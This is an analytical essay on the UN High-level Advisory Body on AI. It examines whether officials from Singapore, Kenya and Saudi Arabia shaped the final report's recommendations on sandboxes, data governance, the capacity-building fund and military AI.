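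The government also gives companies ways to test their systems. AI Verify, a free toolkit from 2022, covers 11 principles. Its software measures fairness, robustness and explainability, and its process checks cover matters that software cannot measure, such as accountability. A second toolkit, Project Moonshot, is for testing generative AI, including by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In October 2023 Singapore opened a sandbox where developers and testers could develop common ways to evaluate generative AI.

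In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Manoj Harjani doubts whether this will be enough. He argues that discussion of AI governance has concentrated on unintended harm such as bias and neglected deliberate attacks and misuse, such as fooling a face recognition system that controls access to a building. He adds that Singapore has stayed out of the debate about superintelligence and dealt with what it can address now.

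The government defends its approach as flexible. When a Bloomberg presenter suggested at Davos in 2025 that Singapore was "pretty relaxed" about regulation, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong answered that it had "an elaborate code of conduct" and kept regulation light because the technology was still changing. This is a reasonable answer for harms that existing law covers. For other harms, much depends on companies' goodwill, since they can choose not to test their systems at all.

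### He on who should have a say

On 5 July 2024, while the Advisory Body was drafting its final report, He spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said policymakers should consult people from all walks of life before making rules for AI, according to Caixin Global's *Everyone Should Have a Say in Making the Rules for AI* (2024). He also urged them to "humbly adopt a continual learning mindset" and to learn from experts in universities and industry.

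Learning from industry carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that should restrain them. He's colleague Andrea Phua recalled in the Ethos interview that a group of junior policymakers asked about this as soon as they heard of the government's work with Google. She thought the question showed an "us versus them" mentality. But it was a reasonable question. Singapore needs the companies' expertise because it is small, and this makes it harder to be strict with them.

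He still held both of his government posts in January 2025.

### The AI Playbook for Small States

Three days after the final report came out, Singapore and Rwanda launched a guide to AI policy for small countries. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced it at the Summit of the Future, according to allAfrica. The guide is for digital policymakers in the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries that Singapore helped found in 1992.

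The *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority compiled with Rwanda's technology ministry, starts from the members' reported lack of money, large home markets, data and skilled people. The members also feared that global norms for AI would take too little account of their circumstances. The four chapters cover skills and infrastructure, the use of AI, public trust and international cooperation.

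Much of the advice consists of examples. Rwanda has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, so a chatbot helps call-centre nurses choose which questions to ask and identify urgent cases. Estonia trains a tenth of its public employees each year. Switzerland helped start a network that lets researchers abroad use supercomputers.

On regulation, the playbook suggests that countries start with existing laws, such as those on personal data and misinformation, and check whether these need updating. It recommends sandboxes for small companies and open-source tools to make testing cheaper. These suggestions are close to Singapore's own practice, and the examples include AI Verify and Project Moonshot, but more than 20 other countries contributed or gave feedback. IMDA belongs to the ministry where He worked, but it is unclear whether he had a part in the playbook.

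Advice of this kind is cheap to share. It does less for a country without reliable electricity, and that was where Thigo's argument began.

### Philip Thigo (Kenya)

In his early work in civic technology, Thigo co-founded a tool for tracking public budgets and helped create Uchaguzi, an election-monitoring platform, according to his UN biography, ECOSOC's *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo*. He was an adviser to President William Ruto when Guterres chose him, and he said he was honoured "to represent Kenya", according to Nairobi News' *Rachel Ruto's employee speaks after landing top UN Artificial Intelligence position*. He later became Kenya's first Special Envoy on Technology, in the Office of the President, where he negotiates with technology companies as well as governments.

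In a 2025 interview with Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, a network for public servants, he argued that countries need the basics in place before they can make much use of AI. Only 24% of people in Eastern Africa were online, and more than 600 million Africans had no electricity. Many countries also lacked the data on health, farming and education to train useful models, and needed better science teaching from primary school onwards.

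He also thought bargaining power was a problem. He said a country with a GDP below $100 billion cannot form an equal partnership with a company worth $3 trillion that may have its home government's support. He wanted fairer credit for poor countries, investors willing to wait for returns, and lower prices for African companies that use large language models.

He thought some countries should share computing power rather than buy their own. Kenya has clean energy and good connections but too little demand to keep large data centres busy, so he proposed that its neighbours use them too. Each country would keep control over its own data, wherever it was stored. He compared this with embassies, which are sovereign spaces but do not isolate the countries that own them. The comparison has limits, because an embassy depends on its host for electricity, and a data centre in Kenya also depends on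 chips that the United States can restrict.

At an industry event in March 2026, Thigo said he negotiated "not just for voice, but for opportunity", according to TelecomTV's *Kenya's tech envoy outlines AI strategy for developing nations*. He meant investment as well as seats at meetings. He added that, as Africa's only technology envoy, he had to speak for the whole continent, although his mandate comes from Kenya alone.

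### Thigo and the first UN resolution on AI

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, halfway through the Advisory Body's work. The United States led it, and Kenya was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. The non-binding resolution encourages countries to make AI safe and trustworthy, and asks richer ones to give developing countries technical and financial help.

Nyambura (2024), in *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list*, credits Thigo with a "key role" in the adoption of the UN resolution on AI. Kenya's part is better evidenced than his. Martin Kimani, then Kenya's ambassador to the UN, said that Kenya had negotiated for passages on development, technology transfer and linguistic and cultural diversity, according to The EastAfrican's *UN resolution on AI co-sponsored by Kenya spells hope for Africa* (2024). These passages match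 Thigo's priorities, but developing countries have also long demanded the same things. He may have advised the diplomats who negotiated.

In 2025, Kenya negotiated for the developing countries on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (Mwaniki, 2025) reports that Tony Oweke of Kenya's UN mission led those talks and that Thigo praised him for it. Thigo described the challenge as "balancing ambition with inclusion".

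### Kenya's AI strategy

Kenya launched its first national AI strategy, for 2025 to 2030, on 27 March 2025. According to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy*, its three main pillars call for modern, accessible digital infrastructure; data that serves both researchers and government; and research and innovation that address local problems such as healthcare. Four supporting pillars cover other needs, including skills, regulation and ethics. Nyambura credits Thigo with leading the strategy's creation, although the information ministry launched it.

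The plan puts foundations first, much as he argued to Rutkowska. Its weak point is regulation. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) describes Kenya as a leader in AI development in sub-Saharan Africa, but finds that a lack of responsive regulation holds back adoption. The strategy lists steps towards a regulatory framework. The accounting firm EY (2025) expects these steps to reduce uncertainty for companies, but they give no protection until the government acts on them.

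### Thigo since the final report

Thigo has remained one of the most active former official members. In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly adopted a Kenyan-led resolution on AI's environmental sustainability. Orwongo (2025), in *Kenya takes global lead as Amb. Philip Thigo champions Africa's role*, describes him as a leader of that effort. Kenya will also host the next international summit on responsible military AI.

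His emphasis has shifted somewhat. In 2025 he complained that talks on AI safety took place in the context of geopolitics and left out inclusion. By August 2026 he was calling the loss of human agency the "number one risk", because people were "outsourcing our lives and our brains" to machines, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). He named child safety and exclusion as the other main concerns. The next month he said that Kenya was working on an AI safety declaration with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

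Kenya also signed a joint declaration that September with the American AI company Anthropic on skills, research, safety and public services. The declaration will test his argument about unequal partners, since Anthropic has far more resources than the Kenyan ministries that will work with it.

### Latifa Al-Abdulkarim (Saudi Arabia)

Al-Abdulkarim is a computer scientist who earned a doctorate on AI in law from the University of Liverpool in 2017. Saudipedia's *Latifa Mohammed al-Abdulkarim* records that she was an AI consultant at the Saudi communications ministry in 2018 and 2019, and that she joined the Shura Council in October 2020. The king appoints all 150 council members, who review and propose laws and question ministries but cannot pass laws themselves. She sits on the committee for transport, communications and information technology.

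According to her Internet Governance Forum biography, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim led the "national strategic direction" of AI as a government adviser. Saudi Arabia set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority in 2019 and published a national strategy in 2020, with targets for 2030 that included 20,000 specialists and about $20 billion of investment. Her ministry job ended before the strategy appeared, so she may have contributed mostly to the early work.

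In 2020 she joined the group of 24 experts that prepared the first draft of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Governments then negotiated the final text. It recommends that they assess AI's effects on people and keep humans responsible for decisions, and that AI not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. It is unclear which passages she worked on.

The public record contains few of Latifa Al-Abdulkarim's own opinions. In December 2024 she moderated a session on transparency at a UN internet forum in Riyadh, and most of her remarks in the transcript, Digital Watch's *High-Level Session 3* (2024), are questions to others. She suggested that measures of transparency and explainability should differ by application, and asked whether the Turing test, which checks if a machine can pass for a human, needed a new version for trustworthiness. Neither remark shows what she wanted from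 international governance. A profile in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Latifa Al-Abdulkarim*, credits her with leading the Shura Council's drafting and review of technology regulations, but does not name any of them.

### Saudi Arabia's AI ethics rules

The Saudi authority published AI ethics principles in September 2023. Its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, explained at the Riyadh session how it encourages organisations to follow them. Organisations register on a platform and answer surveys, and the authority awards badges based on how mature their practices are. Twenty public and private bodies had badges that autumn.

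The badges reward only those who choose to take part, and the surveys depend on honest answers. The Saudi authority also supervises the country's data protection law, so it has to regulate the same AI industry it is trying to build. Saudi courts have imprisoned people for social media posts. The government might use AI to find more such posts, and the appointed assembly is a weak check on it.

In the government's defence, the data protection law is binding, and Saudi Arabia was an early adopter of UNESCO's recommendation. UNESCO's assessment called the country's achievements "a global benchmark", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia praised by UNESCO for achievements in artificial intelligence*, which relied on the state news agency. UNESCO carries out these assessments with the governments concerned, and they are better evidence of a country's plans and institutions than of how its security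 services behave.

### Al-Abdulkarim as a representative

Saudi accounts treat Al-Abdulkarim as the country's representative on the Advisory Body. She "represented" the Kingdom at the first in-person meeting, alongside a delegation from the data authority, according to Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia Participates in UN High-level AI Advisory Body Meeting* (2023). The authority had already hosted a consultation in Riyadh in 2020 on creating such a body.

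In July 2026 she was still a member of the Shura Council. That month the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) listed her in the official delegation to Geneva, where she did represent her government.

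## How far did the officials' national policies shape the recommendations?

Several national policies resemble parts of the final report, but it is hard to show that any of them shaped it. The report expresses only a "majority consensus" and does not attribute any proposal to a particular member. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that the report "has many authors". According to its slides, it held more than 40 working group meetings, and an official could have pressed for a national policy in any of them without the report showing it.

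A good case for influence would show that the official or government held the policy before the report came out, that a passage in the report closely matches it, and that some statement or record connects the two. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because many people were proposing the same few ideas in 2023 and 2024. For example, Al Olama called in 2023 for a body of scientists to keep track of AI research, much like the Scientific Panel. In August 2023, Ian Bremmer, who became one of the two rapporteurs, and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman also argued in *Foreign Affairs* for a scientific body. They modelled theirs on the UN's climate panel, which is also a model in the final report. Bremmer was in a better position than Al Olama to shape that recommendation.

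### National practice in the final report

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI cites a number of national and European practices, mostly in footnotes. These are the main ones:

| Country or region | What the final report cites | Serving official at the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Sandboxes; a national AI institute or office | Yes |
| South Korea | A national AI institute or office | Yes |
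| European Union | An AI office; codes of practice under the AI Act | Through Spain and Germany |
| United Kingdom | An AI institute; a scientific report on advanced AI; its competition authority's findings | No |
| United States | An AI institute; companies' voluntary commitments to the White House | No |
| Switzerland | A network for sharing computing power | No |
| Canada, Japan | A national AI institute or office | No |

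The United Kingdom appears in the report more often than Singapore, although no UK official sat on the Body. The members evidently included countries that had something useful to cite. They did not present any AI policy of Brazil, Kenya, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or the UAE as an example.

Of the officials' national policies, Singapore's sandbox most closely matches a recommendation. Both the capacity network and the fund were to offer sandboxes, and the only institution named in the footnote is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The footnote is carelessly worded, since it seems to class this authority with "financial and medical authorities". Singapore's sandbox is for evaluating generative AI, whereas the Body mainly wanted places where researchers and social entrepreneurs could try out their own ideas. Spain and the UAE had similar schemes, so at least three officials could have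 suggested sandboxes, as could anyone who knew financial regulation.

The national AI offices matter more to the argument, because the members reasoned that the UN needed a dedicated office just as countries did. But the list of those offices covers most of the leading Western and Asian AI powers, and anyone making the case for a UN office would have used it, whatever their own country's policy.

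### Consultations and donors

The list of consultations for 2024 has 47 entries. They include the events in Berlin, Brazil, Riyadh and Seoul, the World Government Summit in Dubai, the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona and a technology summit in Singapore. Seven of the nine officials' countries therefore hosted at least one event.

The list of events is poor evidence of influence, because many of the events were existing conferences and the list does not record what anyone said at them. The Body or the Tech Envoy's office also went to Moscow, China and Silicon Valley for other engagements. Fifteen entries are marked as European and only two as African, yet the recommended fund and capacity network mainly address the needs of poorer countries.

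Governments may also have influenced the recommendations through funding. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI lists Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE among the 11 governments that supported it with funds or help in kind, but gives no amounts or conditions. Donors may have gained some goodwill, but the members also recommended a fund to which rich governments would have been asked to give much more.

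### Singapore's account of its part

Singapore's government has described its role more openly than the other governments have. Teo (2024), in *Minister Josephine Teo’s comments on the A Digital Future for All panel*, said that the Body's inclusive membership had motivated Singapore to contribute "by asking our own Chief AI Officer to be involved". Singapore later invited the whole Body to meet there.

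So the government was involved in He's participation, whether or not it formally nominated him. This is in tension with the rule that members serve in a personal capacity, although someone a ministry puts forward can still speak freely.

Singapore also used its position as host of the meeting on 28–29 May to arrange a session between the Body and fellows from the Digital Forum of Small States, according to AAP's *Singapore Prepares Ahead to Leverage Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future*, a press release. Small-state ministers and officials met separately the next day. MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Digital Forum of Small* (2024) records that they wanted suitable regulation, standards, science-backed tools and training in digital skills. These wishes fit the final report, but they are so general that they would fit almost any report on AI.

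The session with the fellows also came late. ITU's *AI Governance Day* records six conclusions that Artigas reported from the same meeting: scientific information for policymakers, regular dialogue, cooperation on standards, support for the global South, pooled resources and a coordinating mechanism. These outline most of the final report, and Artigas had already spoken publicly about a fund and a small office. The small states may have affected the details but probably did not supply the main proposals.

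Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, said that 12 key questions about AI identified at a conference in Singapore in December 2023 had since informed discussions at the Advisory Body. She did not say which questions, or what came of them. A minister has reason to stress her country's contribution, so her claim is better evidence that members discussed the questions than that the questions changed the report.

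### From the interim report to the final report

In December 2023 the Body was considering a stronger institution than the "light institutional mechanisms" the United Nations announced nine months later to complement existing efforts. It proposed seven functions for international governance, from scanning for risks to peer review and, hardest of all, compliance and accountability. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) presented these as tasks for "a potential institution".

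Between the two reports, the members set aside the hardest functions and added a framework for data. They attributed both changes at least partly to outside feedback, so it is harder to credit either change to an official.

### The decision not to propose an agency

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave several reasons for not proposing an agency. Nobody it consulted had yet made a sufficient case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Member States had little appetite for an expensive new organisation, and the Body's members wanted proposals that were realistic within a year. Respondents had pointed out that such powers would require a treaty first. Others disagreed, and some asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth".

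The members then considered the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Under its system, countries accept safeguards against weapons and receive help with peaceful nuclear energy. The members thought this would transfer badly to AI, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and AI weapons would be neither. The contrast is weaker for the most advanced AI systems, which need huge data centres, and the members conceded in a footnote that the cost of advanced systems was rising. They also considered the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering without a treaty. It relies on peer review and on the damage to countries' reputations if they fail to comply.

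The members did not rule out creating an agency later. Possible triggers included AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses. The members recognised that governments may respond too late if they wait for a threat to emerge. They wanted the Scientific Panel to watch for threats, but this only works if governments act on its warnings.

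The outcome matches Artigas's statement in May 2024 that there was no room for an agency, but her reasons match the members' less closely. In the November remarks that Burleigh reported, she relied on existing treaties and organisations. The members counted 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, but concluded that no UN entity deals with AI comprehensively. They thought an agency premature, whereas she seemed to think it largely unnecessary. She was also not applying European policy to the UN, since the EU has its own AI Office with powers of its own.

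The members' mandate and states' reluctance explain the decision better. The terms of reference made a recommendation on an agency optional and protected national and industry prerogatives. Some members also worked for companies that an agency might have supervised, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but these companies did not necessarily all oppose one. OpenAI's leaders had suggested in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA.

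### The data framework and data protection law

The interim report already contained the idea of linking AI governance to data governance. Governments, academics, companies and civil society groups then asked for something more specific, and the Body held an expert session on data on 13 May. Artigas's six conclusions two weeks later mention data only as a resource to pool. The separate data framework may therefore have taken shape during the summer drafting, unless she left it out of her conclusions.

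The common standards the Body wanted on where training data comes from resemble the EU AI Act's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data. South Korea's approach is less evident. Ko's commission had addressed when developers may use personal data without consent, but the Body avoided that question because its framework would neither create new data rights nor prescribe how existing rights apply internationally. Ko would have had reason to want that limit, since it left Korean law unchanged, but so would a member from any country with its own data law.

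The proposal's wording suggests another source. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote of "data empowerment" and "techno-legal" arrangements, meaning legal rules built into technical systems. Both terms were often used by iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank that had helped develop a scheme called the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture. Its co-founder, Sharad Sharma, was a member of the Body but held no government post. The proposal matches iSPIRT's language more closely than it matches any official's policy. However, the evidence is only shared vocabulary, and Gill, who is also Indian, may have known the same ideas.

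The members also worried about market power. They described the data market as a "wild west" in which some companies sign exclusive contracts for data, and cited the British competition authority. This concern differs from the privacy questions that Ko's commission dealt with.

### The capacity network and the fund

Thigo's arguments fit these recommendations well. The members wrote that poorer countries cannot build AI capabilities without reliable electricity and internet access. They also proposed regional centres that would share computing power, similar to Thigo's plan for neighbouring countries to use Kenya's data centres.

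The dates, however, leave it unclear whether Kenya's policy shaped the recommendations or the reverse. Thigo set out this argument in 2025, the same year as Kenya's AI strategy. He may have said the same things inside the Body in 2024, or he may have got some of the ideas from it. The interim report had already proposed international collaboration on data, computing power and talent in December 2023. Kenya's work on the first UN resolution on AI, in March 2024, is better evidence of an earlier policy. But China led a second resolution, on capacity-building, that summer, so the demand extended well beyond Kenya.

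Cost explains the lack of an agency, but not these recommendations. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI estimated that its proposed fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind. It knew this would be hard to raise, since companies had given the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which finances development projects, only $83,155 since 2017. Members who simply wanted to please rich governments would have left the proposed fund out. Someone must have thought it worth defending. Plausible candidates include Thigo and members from developing countries who were not officials, such as Seydina Moussa Ndiaye of Senegal and Craig Ramlal of Trinidad and Tobago.

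The members singled out a Swiss national project, the International Computation and AI Network, as a possible start for the network. ETH Zurich helped to found it, and Andreas Krause, a professor there, sat on the Body. This is another case in which an academic member was as clearly connected to a proposal as any official.

The UN process also influenced some of Singapore's own work on AI. Consultations on its AI playbook for small states began in early 2024, after the Body's launch, according to Human Resources Online's *Singapore and Rwanda launch first AI playbook for small states*. Teo said the UN process had created the opportunity for the playbook. Later, Teo (2025), in *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, welcomed a UN report on voluntary financing for AI capacity-building. She offered training, playbooks and digital tools from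 Singapore, which are closer to the Body's proposed network than to its proposed fund.

### Military AI

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI held three expert sessions on peace and security, more than on any other subject. In its survey of AI experts, 75% were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict. The Body responded with some of the firmest language in its report. It wrote that AI should not make decisions to kill and wanted a clear red line against AI that selects and attacks targets by itself. It also urged states to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

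None of this became one of the seven recommendations, and the proposed UN office was to focus on civilian AI.

The text is close to Viveros's field, and she had been working on the subject before the Body existed. It goes further than Artigas did on AI in defence. But others could have written it. The members endorsed a treaty that Guterres, who had appointed them, and the president of the Red Cross committee had already called for, and that 120 states supported. Gill had chaired the UN expert group that drafted most of the 11 principles on autonomous weapons that the members cited.

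In September 2023, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, also called for a UN dialogue on the oversight of AI in conflict, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore supports global AI norms*. If He Ruimin argued for this on the Body, it did not lead to a recommendation. The most likely reasons are that UN disarmament forums were already dealing with autonomous weapons, that the Body had to avoid duplicating their work, and that military powers would have resisted. These reasons would have applied whichever officials were members.

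### Outside assessments

Teo called the Body's membership "very inclusive", which is a fair description of its geography. But inclusion can also mean limiting the influence of those who already have power, and by that standard the seats for executives of leading AI companies are harder to defend. Defenders of those seats usually reply that the Body would have known less about the technology without the executives.

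The most detailed criticism of the final report came from Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation that had supported the members throughout. *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) objected that the members had abandoned the interim report's principle of "form follows function". They had first asked which tasks global governance requires, but then filled gaps between existing initiatives instead. GPD wanted more work on aligning countries' rules with human rights, and thought the UN should be able to monitor risks and harmonise standards before it expanded access to AI. It also feared that a central office in New York would give civil society fewer ways to take part than the UN's scattered forums.

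The members had answers to some of these criticisms. They wrote that human rights applied to every recommendation, and they wanted the office to work through other UN bodies where necessary. They also chose proposals that governments might accept. Governments later created the Panel and the Dialogue, although GPD had warned that the plan might attract too little support to matter. GPD's preferred order is also debatable, because countries without computing power would have had to wait longer for help.

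GPD was right that the members put less weight on common rules than they had in December. This makes it less likely that the officials who had worked on binding law, such as Artigas and Aranha, steered the report towards it. Voluntary standards and exchanges of experience are closer to Singapore's approach, but they were also the easiest measures for 39 people to agree on.
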